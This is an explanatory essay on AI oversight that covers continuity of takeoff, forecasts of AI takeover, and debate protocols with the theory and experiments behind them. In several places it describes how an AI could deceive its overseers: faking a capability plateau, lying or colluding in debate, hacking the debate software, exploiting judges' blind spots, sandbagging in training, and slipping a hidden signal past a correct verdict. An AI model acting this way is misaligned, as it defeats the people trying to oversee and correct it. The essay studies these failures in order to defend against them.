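Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, made the broadest claim, that most reasoning about AI alignment and strategy depends on what people assume about continuity. This covers the speed of takeoff and also traits such as how general an AI's reasoning is or how well it can deceive people, which might rise steeply or jump. A steep rise looks like a jump from a distance, but it includes intermediate systems, such as one that has begun to deceive people and is still bad at it. Researchers could study such a system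 and test ideas on it. Kulveit concluded that in that case bootstrapping is "at least hypothetically possible", meaning that people could align a system about as powerful as themselves and use it to keep its successors aligned.

A comment under the essay, evidently by Kulveit, applies this to iterated amplification. In a continuous world, a working amplification scheme should slow down and give a warning when it reaches a cliff, but in a discontinuous one the developers go over the edge at some unknown step.

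Another commenter questioned whether continuity helps when progress is very fast. In their example, someone invents a learning algorithm tomorrow that reaches the level of a preschooler after 24 hours of training and becomes superintelligent in the next 24. Kulveit's side answered that sensible developers would have oversight in place and stop the training in time. A different commenter doubted that developers would know when to stop, since a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level. Someone else suggested that a continuous change is as bad as a jump if it happens faster than people can notice and respond.

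That last suggestion seems right for oversight chains, because intermediate systems help only if somebody has time to examine them. If AI went from preschooler level to superintelligence in 24 hours, the systems in between would exist for minutes. Kulveit himself wrote that continuity doesn't solve alignment, and he distinguished continuity in calendar time from continuity in learning effort. AlphaGo's jump in Go ability looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on training.

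The dispute may also matter less than Kulveit thought. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* observes that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast, and concludes that settling the argument would have relatively few implications for safety work. This is plausible for plans that need decades of preparation, since neither side expects there to be that much time. The outcome matters more for an oversight chain, which could use a series of closely spaced models even if they all arrived within a year, but would have no intermediate models to use if capability rose in a single leap.

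### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano, who now leads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current path, if developers don't slow down. This estimate is separate from the one-in-three chance he once gave to a fast takeoff. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them.

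Christiano's reason was that AI development is increasingly automated, which rapidly raises the amount and quality of research labour. He had described the same feedback to Yudkowsky in 2021. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarked that apart from the timing, the world Christiano described was very close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. Christiano also told Patel that there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth", and he wanted developers to pause work on better algorithms until their own security improved.

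World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, as forecast, and output soon doubles within a single year, takeoff will have been fast by Christiano's 2018 definition. If businesses and regulators react as slowly as Moll and Imas expect, takeoff might still count as slow, but only years after the most dangerous part was over.

It removes the long period in which weaker AI would already have changed the world while people learned how to manage it. It is still compatible with the argument that slightly worse systems come first. A year of very rapid progress can contain many intermediate models, and gaps can remain small if developers choose to train and use those models.

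Confidence in the method hasn't made up for the lost time. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. This would still be a chain of oversight, because people would have to trust each generation's work on aligning the next, but the hardest stages would come when progress is fastest.

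## Does debate work however far the judge is behind?

Debate requires less of the overseer than amplification does. The overseer judges which of two AI systems made the better case against the other, and does not have to stay more capable than they are. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) came up with the scheme while trying to understand amplification better, and argued in *AI safety via debate* that it could in theory align systems exponentially smarter than the judge.

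### How a debate runs

A person asks a question, and two debaters each give an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, perhaps with instructions to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss. Developers train the debaters through self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself.

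Suppose the judge asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side gives up because nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

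The full case for any destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the path they take is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether that's true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

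Go makes debate look promising for very large gaps. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is any good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play the game out from that move and then count the score. AlphaZero went from random to superhuman play with a judge that never improved, the rules of Go. The small steps in its training were from one opponent to a slightly better one.

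### From P to PSPACE

To find out how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, H. "Fast" here means that H runs in polynomial time: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*³. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, grows far more quickly. Complexity theory sorts questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them, and each of these four contains the one before:

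- P: a program can find the answer in polynomial time. Whether a number is prime is such a question.
- NP: a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time if somebody supplies the right evidence. If the question is whether a number has a factor below 1,000,000, the evidence is the factor.
- PSPACE: a program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is who wins from a given Go position when the number of turns is limited.
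- NEXP: a program can check a "yes" in exponential time, from evidence that may itself be exponentially long.

A judge who hears more turns of argument can settle harder questions. In the table, *q* is the question, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

| Who addresses the judge | What H decides | Class | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
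| One model, once | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, a class between NP and PSPACE | Two-round game |
| Alice and Bob, for polynomially many turns | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) | PSPACE | Full debate |

RLHF belongs in the second row, because people only have to recognise a good answer, not find it.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over polynomially many turns gives the right answer. The proof uses a standard result that turns every PSPACE question into a statement like the one in the last row. Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and tries to make H accept, while Bob chooses those marked ∀ and tries to make H reject. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it's false, Bob can win whatever Alice does, so the winner under optimal play reveals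 the answer.

The borrowed result relies on repeated halving. A computation with limited memory can run for 2ⁿ steps, but its full state at any moment is short enough to write down. Suppose Alice lies about the final state. Bob asks her for the state at the halfway point. At least one half of her account must be wrong, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. They repeat this on that half, and after *n* rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can check.

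In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate, PSPACE, using a polynomially deep tree of subquestions. But amplification relies on the person to find the important subquestion, while a debate judge doesn't need to know where to look because the opponent finds it.

### A million numbers in twenty rounds

Suppose the debaters dispute the sum of a list of 1,048,576 numbers. The true total is 50,000,000, but Alice claims it's 50,000,006. The judge can add two numbers and look up an entry, but adding up the whole list at one number a second would take 12 days without sleep.

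1. Alice states the total of the first 524,288 numbers and the total of the other 524,288. The judge checks that these add up to 50,000,006. If they don't, Alice loses immediately.
2. Since 50,000,006 is wrong, at least one of the two totals is wrong too. Bob knows the true totals and picks a wrong one.
3. Alice splits that half into two quarters and gives a total for each, and Bob again picks a wrong one.
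4. After 10 rounds they are arguing about 1,024 numbers, and after 20 rounds about one. The judge looks it up and finds a 1 where Alice's totals require a 7.

If Alice had told the truth, all her totals would have been right, and Bob would have reached an entry that matched her claim. The judge does only 20 additions and looks up one number. A list of a trillion numbers would need just 40 rounds, so the debaters' work can grow about a millionfold while the judge's roughly doubles.

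The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any question debate can efficiently decide, the judge need inspect only about log *n* bits. For the list, Alice could write down every intermediate total in advance. Bob would then need about 20 bits to name one faulty addition among 1,048,575, and the judge would check only that one. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

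### Cross-examination and NEXP

Halving works only if Alice can state the halfway point precisely. If the computation's state at that point is too long for the judge to read, Alice has to describe it vaguely. She can then interpret the description one way if Bob attacks the first half and another way if he attacks the second.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had the same problem with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. *Writeup* illustrates it with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater can reach five by claiming that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice.

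The remedy was to let Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, before he revealed what he would attack. He asks the copy whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the two groups overlap and together don't contain five different primes. If it doesn't, the second group contains only 7. If different copies give different answers, Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. Together, the copies of Alice work like an exponentially long written proof that she can't change once Bob starts attacking it. Nobody has to write the proof out, because Bob only asks about the parts he needs. But he has to know how the copies would answer, so the result again relies on very powerful debaters.

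### What has to be true

The original theorem depends on several conditions:

- Both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power.
- They are equally strong.
- The game stays zero-sum.
- The judge is always right about the small question at the end.
- The question breaks down into small questions of that kind, in few enough rounds for the judge to follow.

The theorem allows any gap between the judge and the debaters, but assumes the debaters are equally capable. Suppose Bob can add up at most 1,024 numbers, and Alice, who can add up the whole list, hides her entire error in one entry. Bob has to guess which half is wrong for the first nine rounds, so his chance of reaching the error is 1 in 512. Alice's lie therefore wins 99.8% of the time, even though the judge is as capable as before. An honest Alice who can't add up half a million numbers will also lose, even if her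 original claim was true, because she'll give a wrong total.

Self-play makes the debaters roughly equal, because both can run on the same weights. One still speaks first, which could be an advantage, but developers can measure this and correct for it. Two copies of a model can also end up knowing different things if each spends its time on its own side of the case. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's earlier internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always easy to refute.

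No real system plays optimally. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal debaters would be nearly honest, but they called this "far from a solid argument". They also described a cycle that training could fall into, in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Pfau, writing for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, argues that even a proof that every equilibrium of the game is honest would need to be accompanied by evidence that training had reached an equilibrium. A model could undermine that evidence by avoiding moves that training would otherwise have reinforced.

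The zero-sum rule is meant to prevent collusion. If both debaters were rewarded for being honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies, because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty. A sufficiently capable debater might also break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. Its opponent would gain by exposing the attempt, but only while the game is still zero-sum.

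A debater who looks for the judge's rare mistakes on small questions can win even if the judge's average accuracy is high. Suppose a judge reads every entry on the list correctly except one, where a 1 looks like a 7. The judge is right more than 99.9999% of the time, but if Alice knows about the bad entry, she can hide her error of 6 there and win every debate about the total. People also have blind spots that are easier to predict than a smudged digit, such as a tendency to accept a poor argument for something they already believe.

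Sums are about the easiest questions to break down. Many real judgments depend on weighing a lot of weak evidence, or on concepts the judge doesn't have. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one line of a proof thousands of pages long. A judge who doesn't know what a "free functor" is might still see that one statement about functors follows from three others. They expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

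Debaters can't break some questions down because the evidence is missing. If nobody ever reveals how a coin landed, debating whether it came up heads is useless. In such cases the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission, but not so much that admitting ignorance becomes the best answer to every question.

### Limiting what the honest side must compute

An honest debater cannot always play the halving game. If a computation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Alice has to know its state after 2⁹⁹ of them, and no computer could get that far. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the honest debater to polynomial time. For a computation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power.

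In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The liar can be far more powerful than the honest debater here, as long as the honest debater can work through the computation, because extra computing power can't make a false step true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to account for tasks that no program can check, such as drafting a contract. They treated human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. During training, the debaters predict what a person would say from what they have already learned about people, and only the judge consults actual people. The number of questions people must answer stays the same however long the computation is, at least if people's answers are consistent.

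The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. According to an older theorem, IP = PSPACE, a weak verifier can check any PSPACE claim by questioning a single untrusted prover. That theorem requires a mathematically precise description of the whole computation, so it fails once the computation uses a black box, while the debate theorem still holds.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, would still prefer to do without the second debater, because they doubt that developers can count on the two debaters being equally able and one of them being truthful. They found single-prover protocols for computations whose result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers were wrong, so the judge only has to spot-check a few answers. Spot checks won't work if the result depends on every one of a million answers, but a debate can handle that case if the second debater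 can point to the wrong one.

Human answers also vary, so the 2023 paper includes a version of debate that allows for this. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out one study because its method is flawed. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

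This works well only when small shifts in the raters' answers can't add up to a large change in the final result. The number of human judgments needed is constant but can still be large. Even in a favourable case, the published protocol calls for millions to settle one disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, because proofs often use generous constants.

The more serious limit is that doubly-efficient debate covers only work that people could have checked in full, given enough time and patience. It suits the reviewer from earlier who could find a security hole in a week but has only ten minutes. It doesn't help when a system's reasoning can't be written out, at any length, in a form people could follow. Giving both debaters more power would extend debate to all of PSPACE, but it also leads to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the honest debater can't find in time. *How to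 Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that avoids such arguments for some questions.

### One stage instead of many

In principle, then, an oversight chain could have a single stage, in which people judge debates between two copies of a system far more capable than they are. There would be no intermediate overseers to pass errors along. A sudden jump in capability from one model to the next wouldn't necessarily matter, because both debaters would improve equally. Recursive reward modeling lacks this protection because the new model's overseer relies on help from the old one.

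But the conditions have to hold for the new, stronger system. Keeping the debaters equally strong may be the easiest. Keeping the judge accurate is harder, because stronger debaters are better at finding the questions that people get wrong. Irving and colleagues thought there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate, but they didn't know whether people are above it. The theorem doesn't answer that question, and experiments with weaker judges have tested it only on particular tasks. A fast takeoff would also leave less time to find out whether training had reached honest play, even though each debate takes little of the judge's time.

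Using the system to oversee a successor would require more than correct verdicts. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater often has many ways to win and can choose among them for reasons of its own. In their model, the debater slightly biases its reports to give the judge information about an unrelated matter. Each bias is too small to affect the verdict, but the information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The debater could therefore choose what the judge comes to believe about that matter, even if the judge gets every answer right.

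## What goes wrong when debaters are strong but not all-powerful?

Real debaters, however capable, have limited computing power. The original theorem assumes that if Alice's argument contains a false step, Bob can find it. Experiments with human debaters showed that people can build false arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

### Physics questions and human judges

Irving hired Beth Barnes to run these experiments at OpenAI. Two people who had studied a physics problem argued for different answers before a judge who didn't know which was right. The problems involved icebergs, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. The first judges, recruited online, often paid too little attention. The researchers then accepted only people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the real problems would be too hard for them.

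In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described how the rules changed each time a dishonest debater found a new way to win.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Debaters state explicit claims, and each round follows up one claim and one objection to it |
| Make true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
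| Use vague words and decide later what they meant | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from before the attack |
| Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing where the debate goes next costs some of the debater's score |
| Overstate how certain a claim is | Scores depend on how accurate each debater's probabilities are |

Human debaters have no copies, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions instead.

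The last change matters because exaggeration usually wins if the judge only picks a winner. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. In the 98 cases out of 100 where the claim turns out true, the exaggerated figure looks better than an honest 98%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the exaggerator gains a little in each of those cases but loses about 260 times as much in each of the other two, so it scores worse on average.

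### A flaw that nobody can find

One tactic still worked after all these changes. A dishonest debater defending a false answer picks a related claim that would support that answer, sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then defends that claim with others of the same kind. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

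Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic. A debater defending a false statement F can choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claim that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can say which without finding out whether A is true. The debater can then use a similar trick to split each claim in two, still with only one false claim overall. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the false one could be any of them.

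Cross-examination doesn't help here. It catches debaters who change their story, but the dishonest debater can settle every detail in advance and answer consistently, and has no hidden knowledge to expose.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for her conclusion to follow, and one is false. Bob knows from independent evidence that the conclusion is wrong, so he knows there is a flaw, but he can't locate it. If the judge asks about step 412, Bob can honestly say only that it is 99.9% likely to be true. Alice says it is true, so they barely disagree about that step or any other, even though they disagree completely about the conclusion.

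Now suppose that Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps are true. Bob lies and says that one of them is false, that he doesn't know which, and that each is 99.9% likely to be true. The judge hears the same exchange as before.

Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the false step, if there is one, is 2%. If all 20 are true, the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.5%. Getting it down to 5% would take about 950 checks, nearly the whole argument.

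In the earlier dispute about a million numbers, Bob could trace the error to a single entry because he knew the true totals. Here he has to guess where the flaw is. Making the debaters equally strong doesn't solve this, since Alice doesn't know either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge needs to read very little, but their proof doesn't help here because it assumes all-powerful debaters. Bob needs only ten bits to name one step out of 1,000, but he doesn't know which step to name. Because of that assumption, the result saves the judge time without widening the gap that the original theorem already allowed. The amount the judge reads also can't shrink much further. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of a question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits of the question and debate combined.

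Bob might object that Alice's argument looks suspicious. This could work in some cases, such as a dispute over whether a huge number is prime. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding a factor. Alice can still claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, and Bob can't tell which claim is false. But he might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than following the test, so his failure to find one is only weak evidence that the number is prime.

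Barnes and Christiano couldn't find such a telltale difference in the physics debates. Honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point to side with the honest debater. Bob's suspicion might rest only on his experience with many physics problems and his feeling that Alice's approach is messy, and he can't prove to a judge without that experience that he is right.

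The evidence for all this is a set of example arguments, not a measured success rate. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically".

### Why the judge's weakness matters again

With all-powerful debaters, cross-examination can settle any question in NEXP. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA. These are questions for which one party can write a proof of manageable length that a judge can check with the help of some random numbers. Debate then adds little to reading one written argument. Obfuscated arguments therefore greatly reduce the capability gap between debaters and judge that debate can handle.

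A model may know the answer through concepts that it learned from a great deal of data and that may have no short explanation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short. The further the judge is behind the debaters, the longer the version the judge needs is likely to be, and the less the debaters' own concepts will help them find a mistake in it. The judge's weakness matters a great deal for real debaters, although the original theorem seemed to make it unimportant.

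Amplification has the same problem. Barnes explained that its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer. The person at the top of the tree of subquestions gets a confident reply whether or not the model could answer them all, and can't always tell a good tree from a bad one without going through all of it.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that "any scalable oversight method" can produce wrong answers of this kind. A model may be good at finding evidence for a claim but not strong enough to find the counterevidence that should decide the matter. The same problem can arise when a model criticises its own work. If it can't find the flaw in a convincing answer, training will reward it for giving that answer.

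### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, June 2025) proposes giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true.

1. Alice answers yes or no to the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which on average is larger if Bob thinks her answer likely.
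2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
4. If the new figure differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it moved the other way, she loses. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
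5. Alice chooses the subclaim to pursue, and they repeat steps 2 to 4. In the last round a person judges a small claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict.

Bob can now deal with the flawed 1,000-step argument. He says that the conclusion has no chance of being true, that exactly one step is false and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She has to pick a step and claim that 99.9% is too low. She'll be right 999 times in 1,000 and gain 0.001 each time, but the other time she'll lose 0.999, so her average gain is zero.

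(In practice the steps would be spread over several rounds, because the cost of Bob's estimates grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and gives probabilities that she can't, on average, profit from challenging. Alice's flawed argument fails even if Bob can't find the flaw, as long as she can't find it either.

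### When a true argument loses

This is a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and Bob lies by giving the same probabilities. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 percentage points out on each step. Alice can correct him in the last round, but she gains only 0.001 by doing so.

The theorem therefore needs a stability condition. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged. A small ρ means small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The stability condition must hold at every split Alice might use in the debate, and she must also be able to answer all the subquestions.

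| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, all necessary | 1 of 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 studies say a drug works, and the majority decides | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies say a drug works, and the majority decides | 17 of 66 | About 4 |

In the last case, Bob must cast serious doubt on many studies to deny the conclusion, and Alice can gain by challenging him on one of them. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so she eventually recovers whatever she lost earlier to Bob's lies.

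With *d* rounds of splitting, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. For three rounds with ρ = 4, that is 64 debates. If Bob chose among 99 claims at random in every round, they would need about 970,000.

When stability fails, the protocol is still safe but less useful. An honest Alice can lose even though both debaters know she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish her fragile argument from a false one. This problem most obviously affects mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, where a computer can check them, and reserving prover-estimator debate for less precise evidence.

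So the protocol widens the gap again, but only for stable arguments. Even then, the saving over writing out the full argument is polynomial, much smaller than the exponential gain in the original theorem.

The proof also leaves open the large practical question of whether training will find a suitable Bob. It shows that one exists by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Resolution wrote when it launched in 2026 that a method like debate is "useless" if its safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them. Irving, who helped design the protocol, still told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

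The main theorem has also changed since 2025. The first version defined stability in a way that made the proof wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 uses the definition above.

### Treating people as a black box

Irving and Simon Marshall argued in June 2025 that a theorem about oversight should *relativise*, meaning that it should still hold when everyone involved can consult a black box such as human judgment.

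IP = PSPACE, the theorem about a single untrusted prover, fails this test because its proof turns a question about yes-or-no values into algebra. The judge then asks what happens when a value is 7 instead of 0 or 1. This works for a formula, but not when a step in the computation is "would a person find this contract fair?", because nobody can ask a person about a contract in which one of the values is 7.

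Two debaters with opposed interests don't need the algebra, and this also holds one level up, at NEXP. In ordinary complexity theory, two cooperating provers who can't talk to each other are enough for NEXP, but the proof of this fails when a black box is involved. Cross-examination between competing debaters still works in that case.

This requirement rules out some theorems that would otherwise seem to show that a person can supervise a vastly stronger system, but it doesn't widen the capability gap across which debate works. Meeting the requirement isn't enough, because the original debate theorem meets it and still assumes that Bob can find every flaw.

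### The best that this kind of debate can do

Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the corrected prover-estimator protocol, proposed a simpler version in October 2026. They wanted to remove two limits of the earlier guarantee. First, the earlier guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so debaters might still get a particular question wrong. Second, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so developers would have to keep retraining him as she changes.

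In the new protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob then calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. If ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge the last claim.

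Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of 99 studies support the drug. If she says that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says that 50 do, Bob objects that a single error would overturn her conclusion. In both cases, he needs to know how the argument fits together but nothing about the studies themselves.

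Over three rounds with ρ = 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 64 debates on average, so just under 300 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching it. This holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. That should make training easier.

The new protocol works for the same stable arguments as before. It makes debate more reliable within the gap that prover-estimator debate allows, but doesn't widen that gap. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better under the same assumptions. If the best available way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ in each of *d* rounds, any method that can only ask people questions needs to ask on the order of ρᵈ questions.

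To go further, researchers would need an extra assumption. They might find a way to use Bob's ability to solve the problem, which the random choice ignores, or learn something about the structure of human judgment so that it is no longer a complete black box. Li and colleagues don't know whether either approach can work.

### A correct verdict with a hidden purpose

All these protocols aim at a correct verdict, but Holland and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a debater who reaches one can still use the debate for another purpose. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. If there are many true arguments that it is, a debater who wants to blame the owner can choose the ones that hint at neglected maintenance. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe but also comes away suspecting the owner, although the debate was not about who was to blame.

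In their model, the hidden signal is a small, steady bias in Alice's estimates of how a person would answer. The information it conveys grows with the number of rounds and the square of the bias, so a bias half as large needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average error over many rounds as well as a single bad estimate. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a steady bias about a tenth the size of the smallest that checking one round can reveal. In the version analysed, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with a large enough steady bias wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy gives the judge more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of sending a signal.

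The mathematics measures what an observer could infer from the debate, not whether a human judge would be swayed. If only the verdict matters, the result doesn't change how large a capability gap debate can tolerate. If the judge's other beliefs also matter, a larger gap may be worse, because debaters with more computing power can have a wider range of biases that don't affect the verdict.

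## What do debate experiments show when the judge is weaker?

Researchers run experiments to test whether real people and models judge better after hearing a debate, because theorems can't show this. They need a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters, and they need to know the correct answers already so that they can score the judge's verdicts.

### Hiding a text or using a weaker model

Experimenters can put a judge at a disadvantage by withholding information. For example, the debaters might read a story while the judge sees only the question and the passages the debaters quote. Experimenters can also give everyone the same information and use a less capable model as the judge.

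In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired members of New York University's debate team to argue about science fiction stories hidden from the human judges. They compared debate with *consultancy*, now the usual baseline. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. This represents a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater can't tell true answers from false ones and nobody argues the other side. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared.

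*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) got better results from model debaters, again with a text hidden from the judge. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without help, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%.

However, a judge who hasn't read the story may be as clever as the debaters, and can understand the decisive sentence as well as they do once somebody quotes it. A judge who lacks ability might read every line of a proof and still miss the error. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, expected superhuman AI to surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, not just in access to information. They therefore tested nine tasks, and in six of them they hid no information from the judge.

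Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. Letting the judge answer alone is a harder comparison. On text tasks where the judge saw the same material as the debaters, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro than it did alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

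Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debate on expert-level questions where two models disagreed and one was right. After a standard debate, weaker judges chose correctly 49.2% of the time, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the two models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. But Jiang and colleagues assume that both models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which an overseer can't take for granted.

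### A critic who knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked judges to mark a stronger model's answers as correct or wrong. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where an answer is correct only if it matches a hidden grid exactly. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. Neither copy had to defend something it thought was false. In the comparison, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

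They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column gives the change in points out of 100.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
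| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
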